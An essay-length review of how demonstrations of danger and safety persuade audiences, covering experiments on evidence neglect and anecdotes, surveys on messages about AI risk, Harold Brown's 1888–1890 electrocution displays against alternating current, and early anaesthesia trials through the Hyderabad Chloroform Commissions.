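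The senders predicted the receivers' reactions accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended closely on those predictions.

Jin and colleagues found this misplaced trust when participants did not get repeated feedback. People who repeatedly learn what was withheld may become more sceptical, but few people see enough demonstrations like the flask crash to learn this way.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had a computer select the evidence, so no sender was trying to mislead participants. Participants at the University of Bonn earned money according to how accurately they estimated the average of six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added others only if needed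 to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

In one round the first number was 150. A participant who guessed "high" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130, but the computer would have shown any other number above 100, so the two missing ones had to be 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average. The best estimate was therefore:

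(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110

A control group of 38 people saw the two 70s on the screen and guessed 109.8 on average. The 74 people who had to infer the 70s guessed 119.4 on average, about halfway between the right answer and the average of the numbers they could see.

Many participants were far from that halfway figure. In the main treatment and two variants of it, 60% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. If audiences for safety displays divide in the same way, an average shift in opinion may combine viewers who were hardly moved with viewers who took the display at face value.

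People might neglect missing evidence because correcting for it is hard, or because they never think of it. Enke's follow-up experiments mainly support the second explanation. Many participants still averaged the visible numbers when the computer withheld numbers at random, which left no selection to correct for. Neglect also rose when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though the missing number was just as easy to infer. An on-screen reminder about the unseen numbers cut neglect by about half.

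Feedback did not help Enke's participants, which seems at odds with what Jin and colleagues report. Participants saw the true average and what their guess would have earned, but nothing drew their attention to the missing numbers, which may be why they learned so little. If so, a reporter at Old Dalby who asked what the board had not tested would have helped viewers more than a later announcement that the board had been right or wrong.

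### Single stories against statistics

A vivid case does not always persuade people more than a table of figures, though many assume it does. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis pooling the results of earlier experiments, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do.

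Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled 61 papers and found that the relative influence of anecdotes and statistics depended on how emotionally engaged people were. Anecdotes had more influence when the threat was severe, when the issue concerned health or when it affected the person judging, and statistics had more influence under the opposite conditions.

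Three of the same researchers had already looked for the mechanism in *Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014). They asked 293 online participants to choose car insurance for a long trip abroad. One policy had better customer ratings, while a colleague's experience favoured the other. Participants relied less on the colleague when the researchers made them care more about the choice without making them feel at risk, but more when they cared because they felt vulnerable. The second result runs against the expectation that people rely more on good data when a decision matters more to them.

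In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, people judged B-12 injections as a treatment for chronic headaches. Single anecdotes influenced their decisions even though they added nothing to the statistics provided. By contrast, in *When and why do people act on flawed science?*, adding an anecdote to research on exercise breaks and tidy classrooms made no reliable difference to how strong or persuasive people found the evidence. That study was small, so it could have missed a modest effect.

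Displays of danger meet most of the conditions that favour stories over statistics. The burning airliner showed, on film, a severe threat to anyone who flies. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025), a meta-analysis of environmental messages, found that stories raised people's sense of risk and that video strengthened the effect. Reassuring displays fit these conditions less well because an intact flask beside a track gives viewers little to feel, though this may not hold for viewers who were already frightened. Statistics tend to count for more with officials who judge a risk to other people.

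The social psychologists Rebecca Krause and Derek Rucker found that adding a story made weak facts more persuasive but strong facts less so. Krause's explanation, in *Facts and stories* (2019), is that stories persuade partly by "disrupting the ability to evaluate facts". If the same is true of spectacles, the Central Electricity Generating Board had less to gain from crashing a train than a maker with weak figures would have, because its drop-test figures were strong.

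These findings can't predict the effect of a particular film. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reviewed 30 meta-analyses of choices such as whether to stress gains or losses. It concluded that the effects of such choices are small, and undependable even when the conditions are specified. This is a reason to treat lists of conditions like the one from Freling and colleagues as rough tendencies.

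Strong reactions to a vivid failure are also sometimes justified, because a single failure can be strong evidence. The headache experiment shows a mistake more clearly than most experiments do because its statistics already contained all the useful information in the anecdotes.

### Audiences for messages about AI

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 used written scenarios, talks, articles and warnings to measure how people respond to messages about the risks and safeguards of AI. None of the studies described here showed participants a developer's own demonstration or safety report, so they provide only indirect evidence about how people respond to those.

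*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the most informative experiment, which was randomised. AI researchers imagined working at a company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Of the 178 who read the control version, which did not mention safeguards, 54% supported the project and 20% opposed it. Of the 179 who read that the project had no safeguards, 22% supported it and 56% opposed it. The control group was much more favourable than it would have been if it had taken silence about safeguards to mean there were none. However, these researchers had less reason for suspicion than a buyer facing a seller, because nobody in the scenario had chosen to withhold information.

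Talks can change people's views considerably, at least for an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Everyone had chosen to attend, and comparing answers before and after cannot separate the effect of the speaker's arguments from that of spending an evening on the subject. People who already knew the topic well changed their views less. Similarly, when AI experts read articles on safety for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), any rise in their concern was too small to distinguish from chance.

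Warnings may change how people use a product without changing what they think of it. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that adds risk warnings to chatbot conversations. Users rated the chatbots' answers as less consistently correct during the period with warnings than in the month before, but their overall trust in chatbots did not change. In follow-up responses, 13 users described the tool as a reminder, a check, a source of reassurance or a safety net. A company that adds warnings to its product might therefore lead users to check more answers and also to feel safer.

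Evidence on certificates and safety labels is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites studies in which labels had no effect on trust, and others in which seals on shopping websites raised it. It also describes a proposal that labels increase trust in a system people consider fairly untrustworthy, but add nothing past a tipping point at which the system seems trustworthy enough. That would fit Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, in which makers whom the public distrusts have the most to gain from a test.

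### Low stakes, no reply and no later news

Enke's participants could earn at most 18 euros for an accurate guess, and Brenner's students received course credit whatever they answered. People might think harder about a flask train that passes their own house. The insurance experiment suggests that feeling at risk can make judgement worse, but its participants answered questions online about an imaginary trip.

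Laboratory audiences also either hear no reply from a rival or hear one under unusually fair conditions. Brenner's fully informed students received both sides' arguments together and at similar length. Outside the laboratory, a critic's answer may come weeks later and reach fewer people, which would leave audiences more susceptible to a display than these experiments suggest. Audiences would be less susceptible if reporters put the criticism to the organiser on the spot.

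The participants also get no later news. Enke's sessions lasted about 50 minutes, and the Harvard survey ended with the event. Someone who watched the airliner burn in 1984 could later read the FAA's explanation, hear about other crashes and take dozens of uneventful flights. A study that ends within the hour cannot measure how much of the first impression would remain after that.

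## Killing animals to discredit alternating current, 1888 to 1890

In 1888 Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, killed dogs in front of New Yorkers to show that alternating current was too dangerous for lighting houses. Unlike people in a laboratory study, his audience lived under the wires in dispute, could read furious replies from the other side, and had years of later news to judge by. Many of his letters survive among Thomas Edison's papers at Rutgers University, along with notes by the Edison employee who ran most of the trials, so we can compare the public displays with the private trials that came before them.

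### Two ways to light a house

Direct current, then usually called continuous current, flows in one direction, while alternating current reverses direction many times a second. Edison's company had sold direct current at about 110 volts since 1882. At that voltage it needed heavy copper wires and could reach customers only within about a mile of the generating station. George Westinghouse entered the business in 1886 with alternating current, whose voltage a transformer can raise or lower. He could send it along thin wires at 1,000 volts and reduce it to about 100 before it entered a building. By the end of 1887 he had 68 stations and Edison had 121. An older business lit streets with arc lamps, which ran in long strings at thousands of volts on either direct or alternating current.

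Edison had a lot to lose, but he also seems to have believed his warnings. In a private letter in 1886, he predicted that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. Edison's company had bought the patents for an alternating system, but he wrote in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, a November 1889 article, that he had persuaded the company not to sell one.

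Brown's interests are harder to determine. He had worked for an arc-lighting company and held patents for running arc and incandescent lamps on the same high-voltage circuit. He later had to explain that he had never intended such voltages for use in homes.

Brown entered the dispute after New York's electric wires killed three people in the spring of 1888. His letter to the New York Post of 5 June 1888, which the archive misdates to 1889, named them as a boy called Streiffer, a Mr Witte and William Murray. Brown was almost sure that overloaded arc-light circuits had killed Streiffer and Witte, and he attributed nearly all arc-lighting deaths to "pulsating" current, which flows one way but unevenly. He did not blame alternating current for the three deaths, though later accounts often do. Later in the letter, he called alternating current "damnable" and said the authorities should limit it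 to 300 volts.

His opponents answered that he had no evidence. At a meeting of the city's Board of Electrical Control in July, they passed on stories of electricians who had survived alternating shocks of up to 1,000 volts. These stories prove that people can survive such shocks, but not how often they do, because anyone who was killed could not tell their story.

### Eighteen dogs in private

Brown asked Edison to lend him instruments, and Edison offered him the use of his New Jersey laboratory and the help of its electrician, Arthur Kennelly. Kennelly wrote about two dogs in his notebook entry of 9 July 1888. He wrapped one foreleg and the opposite hind leg of one of them, a small black mongrel, in wet cotton and wire, then put 800 volts through the dog for about two seconds. It died some minutes later.

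The first dog killed in the campaign against alternating current almost certainly died of direct current. Kennelly wrote that he applied the current "direct", which could just mean that he connected the generator straight to the dog. But he noted separately when he made a current alternate, and he did so only with the next animal.

The next dog received 290 volts of direct current for one second and was "not much hurt". Kennelly then reversed the current 11 times a second at the same voltage, which left the dog weak for several minutes. He then gave it 800 volts for three seconds, reversing 17 times a second, and it died within half a minute. It died faster than the first dog, but it had already had two shocks and the fatal one lasted longer. The current also reversed far more slowly than in commercial machines, which Edison said usually reversed about a hundred times a second.

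Three days later, somebody at the laboratory touched the terminals of the same generator at 1,200 volts with dry hands. Kennelly's entry of 12 July 1888 lists a strong shock, dizziness, a headache and two small scars. Evidently the severity of a shock depended heavily on the quality and length of the contact. By his entry of 17 July, Kennelly had reached dogs 17 and 18.

### The dog at Columbia College

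On 30 July, Brown demonstrated his findings to an invited audience at Columbia College. *The Cruel Animal Testing Behind Thomas Edison's Quest* (Kean, 2021) describes a 76-pound Newfoundland mix in a wooden cage surrounded by wire mesh. Reporters disagreed even about the dog's temperament. According to notes in *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958), a trade journal called it mild, while the New York Herald said it had "a vicious eye and ready tooth".

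Brown gave the dog a series of direct-current shocks, rising to 1,000 volts, which it survived, and then killed it with about 300 volts of alternating current. Some of the audience shouted for him to stop, and others walked out.

Because the dog received both currents in that order, nobody could tell how much the earlier shocks had contributed to its death. P. H. Van der Weyde, a critic of Brown's, attacked the experiment in a paper to the National Electric Light Association, a trade body. In a letter to the Electrical Review of 7 September 1888, Kennelly disputed much of that paper but conceded that Van der Weyde's point about what could be deduced from this dog was "undeniable". The association also overclaimed when, after hearing the paper, it voted unanimously that neither current was dangerous.

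Brown had already tried to answer the objection. On 3 August he killed three fresh dogs in quick succession with 300 volts of alternating current. A dog in the other display had survived 1,000 volts of direct current, so together the two displays were reasonable evidence that alternating current was deadlier. The comparison would have been better if Brown had also given direct current to several fresh dogs for the same length of time. The displays also gave no hint that 800 volts of direct current had apparently killed a dog in Kennelly's laboratory.

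The audience also saw little of the company behind the event. Brown wrote to Kennelly on 4 August 1888 that the repeat was "a fine exhibit". No one from the alternating-current companies had come, he wrote, so it was "just as well" that no Edison man had been there either. Everyone present had signed a report, which he had sent to the Associated Press. Two days later Frank Hastings, the treasurer of the Edison Electric Light Company, wrote to Kennelly to arrange the return of the equipment. In Brown's defence, he later said he had invited the alternating-current companies to check his measurements with their own instruments, and they could have narrowed the dispute by accepting.

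### Two calves and a horse

New York had meanwhile decided to replace hanging with electrocution from 1 January 1889, without specifying the type of current. The Medico-Legal Society, an association of doctors and lawyers, took on working out the details. Frederick Peterson, who chaired its committee, had assisted Brown at Columbia. Other members objected that a dog weighs less than a man, so on 5 December Brown brought larger animals to Edison's laboratory. The committee, the press and Edison watched.

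Some later accounts mention four calves, but Kennelly and Brown's technical note of 6 December 1888, a copy of Brown's own notes, lists two calves and a horse. The table combines this note with the voltages in Kennelly's letter to Brown of the same date.

| Animal | Alternating current applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First calf | 100 volts for 30 seconds | Collapsed, then stood up nine minutes later |
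| First calf | 770 volts for 8 seconds | Died at once |
| Second calf | 750 volts for 5 seconds | Died at once |
| Horse | One brief tap, voltage uncertain | Uninjured |
| Horse | 5 seconds, with seven test lamps glowing red | Uninjured |
| Horse | 15 seconds at the same setting | No apparent injury |
| Horse | 25 seconds, with the seven lamps at full brightness | Died |

Four of the seven shocks failed to kill, and Brown's notes do not mention any use of direct current.

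Poor equipment explains some of the failures. Brown meant to give the first calf 1,100 volts through a transformer, but the voltage fell to 100 as soon as he connected the animal. This was the day's only test at roughly the voltage that Westinghouse's customers had in their rooms. The calf fell down but survived half a minute of current between its forehead and back. A single calf is weak evidence about people, but the result did little to support the case against house lighting.

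During the demonstration on the horse, the voltmeter broke, so Brown had to judge the voltage from the glow of a string of lamps. He had attached the wires to the horse's forelegs, and doctors in the room warned that the current would miss the heart and spine. Kennelly explained that attaching the electrodes to the horse's head and back had been difficult.

Brown's circular of December 1888 described the killing of animals "weighing as much as or more than a man" but did not mention the shocks that failed. It also reported that the Medico-Legal Society had voted unanimously on 12 December to recommend alternating current for executions.

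That vote was more reasonable than the display might suggest. The committee wanted to know whether alternating current could kill a large animal quickly with well-placed electrodes, and the tests on calves showed that it could. A comparison would have shown whether direct current was also an option, but the committee did not need one to establish that alternating current could work.

Brown also wanted to use the result against alternating current in house lighting. In a letter to Kennelly of 6 December 1888, he predicted that its adoption for executions would make this fight "a much easier one". But an executioner wets the skin, picks the most vulnerable path through the body and holds the current on, whereas an electrical system is supposed to prevent all three. Edison's presence may also have influenced the committee as much as the calves did. Brown wrote that Edison's talk with its members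 had "carried great weight".

### Which current was deadlier at the same voltage

Brown was broadly right that alternating current is more lethal than direct current at the same voltage. The best early estimate is in Kennelly's letter to the New York World of 20 August 1888. He wrote that a dog with the wet contacts he used on its legs would die within 30 seconds at between 300 and 700 volts of direct current, or between 100 and 250 volts of alternating current. On average, he judged alternating current two and a half to three times as fatal.

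Kennelly's figures also show that comparing two dogs, one on each current, could not reliably measure how much deadlier alternating current was. On either current, the hardiest dog needed more than twice the voltage that killed the frailest. The voltage ranges for the two currents did not overlap, so any such comparison would have correctly found that alternating current killed at a lower voltage. But a frail dog on direct current and a hardy one on alternating would give a ratio of 300 to 250, or 1.2, while a hardy dog on direct current and a frail one on alternating would give 700 to 100, or 7.

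The Columbia display agrees fairly well with these figures. Kennelly thought that death within two seconds took about three times as much voltage, which implies 900 to 2,100 volts of direct current and 300 to 750 of alternating. A dog could therefore survive brief shocks of 1,000 volts of direct current and die at 300 alternating without any trickery. A lawyer later alleged that Brown had hidden his use of weaker currents in the direct-current trials.

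Edison's article quotes the French physiologist d'Arsonval, who worked outside the American contest. He found that an alternating machine killed animals above 120 volts, while a 420-volt battery killed them only when he repeatedly interrupted its current. Like Kennelly's ratio, these results suggest that alternating current kills at a lower voltage than direct current, although Edison chose the quotation.

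Tatum's later experiments on dogs, quoted in Tesla Universe's *Newspaper and magazine articles related to Nikola Tesla*, found that the danger of alternating current depends on how fast it alternates, which Brown's audiences had not heard. At 4,500 alternations a second, it was less deadly than a continuous battery current, but it was much deadlier at a few hundred than at 4,500.

Prevost and Battelli, in *La mort par les courants électriques* (1899), applied between 1,200 and 4,800 volts to 22 dogs. They reported that the mechanism of death was entirely different from that at low voltage. A ratio Kennelly measured in the low hundreds of volts may therefore not hold for a street wire carrying thousands.

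### Which system was more dangerous in use

A current can be deadlier at equal voltage and still belong to the safer system, because people rarely touch the two currents at equal voltage or equally often. To compare the systems' safety, someone would have needed to divide the deaths from each by a measure of exposure, such as miles of live wire or customers served.

In a letter to Edison of 22 October 1889, Brown counted 10 deaths from electric lighting in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888, and thought these were little more than half of the true total. He took the rise as proof that alternating current had "greatly increased the death rate". But his totals don't account for the industry's rapid growth. Westinghouse opened his first commercial station at the end of November 1886 and had 68 stations thirteen months later. Deaths rose 4.2-fold in two years, so if the amount of live wire also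 rose 4.2-fold, the risk per mile did not change.

The totals also mix different currents. Brown enclosed a list of 18 recent reports, though one dated from 1881. He labeled ten of them alternating current, and several of the others involved arc-light circuits on pulsating current. Edison, who cited nearly a hundred deaths in his article, admitted that most of the victims worked for lighting and telegraph companies. He also classed direct current at 2,000 volts as dangerous to life. The deaths he cited were therefore good evidence against high voltages on badly maintained wires, which were found in both alternating and direct current systems.

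Brown had a better argument about how accidents happened. In a house with alternating current, he wrote, only a thin layer of cotton or silk in the transformer separated the customer from the street voltage, and lightning or damp could breach it. Elihu Thomson, whose company competed with both Edison and Westinghouse, shared this worry and had advised against alternating current until he found a protective device for the transformer. Westinghouse replied that a working transformer reduced the risk of fire by isolating the house from the main wires, while direct current provided no such isolation. Edison unintentionally gave that reply some support in his article, where he described a fault near Wall Street in which his own 110-volt wires melted several feet of iron tubing and some of the paving above.

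The most relevant test, in October 1889, used no animals and examined wires that people might touch. At Brown's request, inspectors from the city's Health Department connected a voltmeter between the earth and nine working alternating-current circuits. According to Brown's letter to Edison of 7 November 1889, they found between 150 and 600 volts on every circuit, although earlier tests had shown the insulation to be very good. Brown explained that miles of cable store charge in a way that a short laboratory circuit does not. But the inspectors do not seem to have tested any direct-current circuits for comparison, and a voltmeter reading alone does not show how much current would flow through a person.

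The inspectors recommended a limit of 260 volts, close to the 300 that Brown had wanted from the start. The experiments on dogs provided little support for a limit in this range. Kennelly's dogs died at 100 to 250 volts, and Edison saw one die at 168, so 300 volts was not safe if dogs were a good guide to people. If people could stand much higher voltages than dogs, the dogs' deaths were no reason to set the limit at 300. Brown had instead reasoned that at 300 volts the leakage to earth would be too weak to kill, so a person could be killed only by grasping both wires.

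Brown's rules also treated the two currents very unequally. They would have allowed 50 arc lamps on a direct-current circuit, which comes to 2,500 volts at Edison's figure of 50 volts a lamp. If alternating current is two and a half to three times as lethal, that is about as dangerous as 830 to 1,000 volts of alternating current. Brown would have allowed the direct current in the street, with better insulation and automatic cut-offs, but banned alternating current at those voltages.

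The limit would also have destroyed most of Westinghouse's commercial advantage. For a given amount of power, the fraction lost in a wire is proportional to the wire's resistance divided by the square of the voltage. Going from 1,000 volts to 300 without losing more power would have required (1,000/300)², or about 11 times, as much copper. Brown wrote in his circular that the limit would require "about twice as much additional wire", or three times the original amount. With that much wire, the share of power lost would have been nearly four times as high as at 1,000 volts.

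### Thirty deaths

By 1890, Brown was publicly blaming alternating current for 30 deaths. Westinghouse took this as a charge against his own company. The trade journal Electrical Engineer investigated and could trace at most two of the deaths to Westinghouse installations. According to Hughes's notes, Westinghouse's agents found only one death that alternating current might have caused.

These low figures came partly from people with a stake in the answer. In a letter to Westinghouse on 4 April 1889, Brown said that Westinghouse's own electrician had publicly admitted knowing of at least three deaths. Brown also named victims, including Isaac Horton, a porter who died in Buffalo in February 1888 after he seized the bridle of a horse that was touching a fallen telephone wire. The other end of the wire lay against a Westinghouse line carrying 1,000 volts. Brown named Westinghouse for only one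 of the 18 deaths on his list, that of a telephone lineman in St Louis in August 1889.

So Westinghouse's system had almost certainly killed people, though far fewer than 30 deaths could be documented. Even though Westinghouse was cleared of most of the deaths, alternating current could still have caused them, because other companies sold it too. Brown's own figures were unreliable. In December 1888 he claimed more than fifteen deaths in a year, and by November 1889 he claimed 40 in all. He gathered these cases from newspapers and letters, often without knowing much about the circuit.

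### A duel and forty-five letters

Westinghouse answered the December display in a letter to the New York Post of 10 December 1888, which other papers also printed. He accused Brown of commercial motives and cited a man who had survived three minutes of alternating current. He boasted of orders for 48,000 lights in a single month, against a reported 44,000 a year for the Edison company. According to Brown, Westinghouse also called alternating current "less dangerous than the continuous", a claim that Kennelly's measurements contradict.

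In his reply to the New York Times of 18 December 1888, Brown denied that he had ever worked for Edison and challenged Westinghouse to a duel. Westinghouse would take alternating current through his body while Brown took direct current, before a group of electrical experts, and the voltage would rise until one of them gave up. Westinghouse did not accept.

The offer suggests that Brown sincerely believed alternating current was deadlier than direct current at equal voltage. Westinghouse's refusal is very weak evidence about his product, because customers could use his lamps without touching the street wires. Brown would probably have won the duel, but the public would have learned nothing from it about the transformers in their houses.

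Brown's denial looked less credible in August 1889, when the New York Sun published 45 letters that someone had stolen from his office. Brown more or less confirmed they were genuine by offering a $500 reward for the thief. In a letter dated 19 February 1889, Hastings gave Brown a list of Missouri officials and suggested sending each a pamphlet. In other letters, Edison provided a testimonial for Brown to show the mayor of Scranton, and Kennelly, at Edison's prompting, suggested an experiment that would help Brown's side in court.

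Brown's letter to Edison of 27 March 1889 was the most damaging. The state had asked Brown to buy alternating-current generators for its executions, and he wanted $5,000 to obtain Westinghouse machines. He also planned to use one in a public efficiency test that would "head off investors". The money would appear to come from Thomson-Houston, the rival company that employed Elihu Thomson. Brown reported in another letter to Edison in May that the state had bought three Westinghouse generators "as a result of my work".

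Edison's company lent Brown equipment and helped with his mailing list, which gave it some influence over which tests took place and which results people heard about. Readers who had taken Brown for a lone engineer worried about public safety therefore had reason to give his displays less weight. The company's help does not show that Brown was on its payroll when he denied it, and it does not change the voltage needed to kill a dog. Westinghouse sought help with publicity as well, putting a newspaper reporter on his payroll in October 1889 to handle the press, according to the notes to The Parrot and the Igloo.

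### Whom the displays persuaded

Brown most clearly won over the Medico-Legal Society, whose advice the prison authorities followed. Some city governments may have listened too, since Brown boasted to Edison of a list of cities that had shut out high-voltage alternating current. But the state law he had thought "certain" after the August display never passed. Bills to limit the voltage failed narrowly in Ohio and Virginia. Edison spoke for the Virginia bill in February 1890, and its opponents pointed out that only two of the fourteen Virginia towns with electricity used his system.

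Buyers were the hardest to persuade. By 1889, Westinghouse's company led the incandescent lighting business, and by 1917 alternating current made up more than 95% of the electrical energy generated in the United States. This does not prove that buyers had judged the danger correctly, because they also cared about price and distance, and they were often not the people who walked under the wires. Even Edison wrote, in a letter to Edison General Electric of 30 October 1889, that the company required an alternating system modelled as closely as possible on Westinghouse's, though he may have meant this as a tactic against Westinghouse. Within days, he told the public in his article that he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely.

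Accidents in the street probably did more to improve safety than the demonstrations on dogs. On 11 October 1889, the lineman John Feeks died on New York's overhead wires. Edison was almost certainly referring to Feeks when he described a death watched by "several thousand people". Further deaths like his pushed the lighting companies to repair their systems. Unlike the demonstrations, these accidents happened on the wires that people were worried about.

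### Kemmler's execution

William Kemmler, a street merchant convicted of murder, was the first person New York sentenced to die by electricity. An expensive lawyer, widely assumed to be working for Westinghouse, appealed, arguing that the method was cruel and unusual. At the hearings in 1889, Edison testified that 1,000 volts of alternating current would easily kill any man, and the appeal failed.

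The execution took place on 6 August 1890. After the first application of current, witnesses saw that Kemmler was still breathing. The electricians switched the current on again, and he died. The next day's New York Times had the headline "Far Worse Than Hanging", according to RF Cafe's *Correcting a Misquote in the Edison vs. Tesla re "Battle of Currents"*.

Kemmler's death disproved the claim by some of Brown's opponents that alternating current was harmless, though the earlier evidence should have been enough. His execution also refuted Edison, who had written nine months earlier that alternating current through any living body meant "instantaneous death", because Kemmler was still breathing after a shock. The electricians had misjudged the dose even though they chose the electrodes, the voltage and the timing. This was a reason to doubt how well results from calves applied to people,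 but the public could learn nothing new from it about the risk from a lamp at home.

### Topsy the elephant

An elephant called Topsy was electrocuted with alternating current at Coney Island on 4 January 1903, about ten years after the contest between alternating and direct current had ended. The Edison company had merged with Thomson-Houston in 1892 to form General Electric, which sold alternating-current equipment, and Edison had left the electric-lighting business. Many people nevertheless believe that he killed Topsy to frighten the public away from alternating current.

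The owners of Luna Park, a new amusement park, arranged the killing. They wanted publicity, and they said they could no longer control Topsy, an elephant who had killed a spectator the year before. They planned to hang her and charge admission, but the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals objected. Instead, the owners fed her carrots laced with cyanide, and electricians put 6,600 volts through her for ten seconds, with a steam winch ready to strangle her.

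The electricians came from a Brooklyn power company that still used Edison's name but no longer had any connection with him. A crew from his film company recorded the event, and the surviving film carries the credit "Thomas A. Edison". Edison was not there, and there is no evidence that he and the park's owners ever discussed it.

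## Anaesthesia: public operations, animal trials and counts of deaths

Hospitals could count both their patients and their deaths, so doctors who gave anaesthetics could work out a death rate, which nobody in the electric-lighting dispute had done. They still argued for more than sixty years about whether chloroform was more dangerous than ether. The men who ran the largest animal trials of the period wrongly concluded that chloroform was perfectly safe if given according to their rules.

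### Two operations in Boston

Horace Wells, a dentist in Hartford, Connecticut, began pulling teeth under nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, in December 1844. A few weeks later he demonstrated the method to doctors and dentists in Boston. His patient cried out, and the audience took the gas for a fraud. Popular accounts often place the demonstration in the operating theatre of Massachusetts General Hospital. *Horace Wells' demonstration of nitrous oxide in Boston* (2013), a reconstruction from 21 statements and five newspaper notices, finds no primary evidence for that location and suggests that the demonstration took place in a public hall around the end of January 1845.

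Wells later explained that he had taken the bag of gas away too soon. Suppose that nitrous oxide prevents pain four times in five when a beginner gives it, and that a useless gas never does. A cry of pain is then five times as likely if the gas is useless, so a dentist who had given it an even chance of working should have lowered that chance to about 17%. The audience was right to lose confidence, even though the gas did work. Dentists took it up again in the 1860s, and by about 1880 patients had inhaled it more than a million times, by one estimate, with no more than ten deaths.

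Unusually, Wells's private trials had gone better than his public one. He had about a dozen successes in Hartford, but nobody in Boston had seen them.

William Morton, a dentist and Wells's former partner, gave a more successful demonstration on 16 October 1846. At Massachusetts General Hospital he gave ether vapour to a young man, Gilbert Abbott, while the surgeon John Collins Warren cut into a tumour on Abbott's neck. Abbott lay quiet, and said afterwards that he had felt scraping but no pain. Patients rarely lay quiet during surgery, so this one operation was strong evidence that ether could prevent surgical pain.

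Abbott's survival, like any single success, was almost no evidence about how often ether kills. It favoured a death rate of one in 16,500 over one in 100 by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01.

Morton had money at stake. He coloured and scented the ether to disguise it, called it Letheon, and obtained a patent in November 1846 jointly with Charles Jackson, a chemist who had advised him. The hospital's surgeons would not use it for a major operation until he told them what it was. Jackson then claimed the discovery for himself. So did Wells, based on his work with nitrous oxide, and Crawford Long, a Georgia doctor who had operated under ether in 1842 but had not published it. The quarrel reached Congress, where Morton sought a reward of $100,000. The dispute was over who had first prevented pain, so it gave none of the four a reason to count deaths.

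### Chloroform and its first deaths

James Young Simpson, who taught midwifery in Edinburgh, disliked how the smell of ether clung to everything. Buxton's *A Note Concerning the Action of Chloroform* (1890) describes how Simpson and two colleagues inhaled chloroform together, and how he decided it deserved a longer trial after one colleague snored and the other struggled. He published a pamphlet in November 1847. The French physiologist Flourens had tried a similar liquid on animals that March and judged it too dangerous for general use.

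On 28 January 1848, 15-year-old Hannah Greener died near Newcastle after inhaling chloroform for an operation on her toenail. Her death is the first of 13 listed in *On the Administration of Chloroform* (1851) by John Snow, a London doctor who specialised in anaesthetics. Snow blamed the practice of dripping chloroform onto a handkerchief, which gave no control over the strength of the vapour. Ten of the twelve cases where he knew the method involved a handkerchief or napkin.

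That does not show that handkerchiefs were more dangerous, because Snow had no count of the patients who survived each method. If five in every six patients breathed from a handkerchief, the two methods had the same death rate. Snow also left out a man who died at a dentist's with an inhaler over his face, and blamed that death on fright and a diseased heart. He may have been right about the cause, but he designed inhalers and the omission helped his case.

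His animal experiments were better evidence. *The Cause and Prevention of Death from Chloroform*, an 1852 report of a medical meeting, describes experiments in which he controlled the strength of the vapour. Dogs, cats and rabbits that breathed air with 3 to 5% chloroform took ten to fifteen minutes to die, and their hearts kept beating for about a minute after breathing stopped. At 8% or more they died very suddenly, with heart and breathing stopping together. In three experiments the heart stopped first.

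### The Hyderabad Commissions

Whether chloroform stopped the breathing or the heart first determined what a doctor should watch. The Edinburgh surgeon James Syme taught that chloroform was safe as long as the person giving it watched the patient's breathing. London teachers wanted the pulse checked as well. If chloroform could stop the heart of a patient who was still breathing normally, Syme's method would give no warning.

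Edward Lawrie, a British army surgeon who ran the medical school in Hyderabad, India, had been Syme's pupil. The *Hyderabad Chloroform Commission*, an account from May 1890, traces the inquiry to his "veneration" for Syme and his wish to prove him right. The Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad, agreed to pay for it.

Lawrie announced the first results in January 1889 at the school's prize-giving, in front of the Duke and Duchess of Connaught. *Chloroform Administration* (1889) reports his speech. He said his colleagues had killed 128 street dogs with chloroform, varying the dose and method in every way they could, and the heart had never been dangerously affected until after breathing had stopped. He added that he had supervised 40,000 or 50,000 administrations to patients without a death. He was almost willing to say that his students gave chloroform with "guaranteed safety", and he never let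 them feel the pulse.

Doctors elsewhere had seen only part of the evidence and were reluctant to accept this, so the Nizam's government offered the Lancet, the London medical journal, £1,000 to send a representative to a second commission. The journal chose Thomas Lauder Brunton, an authority on heart drugs. According to *Sir Thomas Lauder Brunton, F.R.S. (1844-1916) about his visit to Hyderabad* (Ala, Ramachari and Kumar, 2010), he stayed for 57 days, and doctors and nobles of the court entertained him lavishly.

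Brunton's agreement was stronger evidence than that of Lawrie's own staff. A review of the *Second Report of the Hyderabad Chloroform Commission* (1890) observed that if Brunton had gone out to Hyderabad with the usual views on the dangers of anaesthetics, he must have changed them. But Lawrie presided over the commission, and members of the first one helped with the work. The Nizam provided the best safeguard by having every recording photographed and offering copies to the world's main medical libraries, so that critics could check the traces.

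The second commission did two kinds of experiment. In the first, the experimenters gave chloroform to dogs, monkeys and other animals that were healthy or diseased, starved or just fed, with or without morphine and other drugs. They found out when the heart stopped by listening to the chest, watching a needle stuck into the heart, or opening the animal. In the second kind, which numbered about 150, they joined an artery to a pressure gauge that drew a continuous line on a revolving drum. They poisoned some animals with phosphorus beforehand to imitate fatty disease of the heart. Breathing stopped before the heart every time.

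Sources differ on how many animals the Hyderabad experiments used. Lawrie gave a figure of 565, which Harsant repeated to British readers in *Chloroform versus Ether* (1891). A review of the full report, *The "Lancet" and the Hyderabad Commissions on Chloroform* (1897), gives 430 for the second commission, and *The Hyderabad Commission on the Action of Chloroform* (1889) gives 141 dogs for the first. These add up to 571, so Lawrie was probably counting both commissions.

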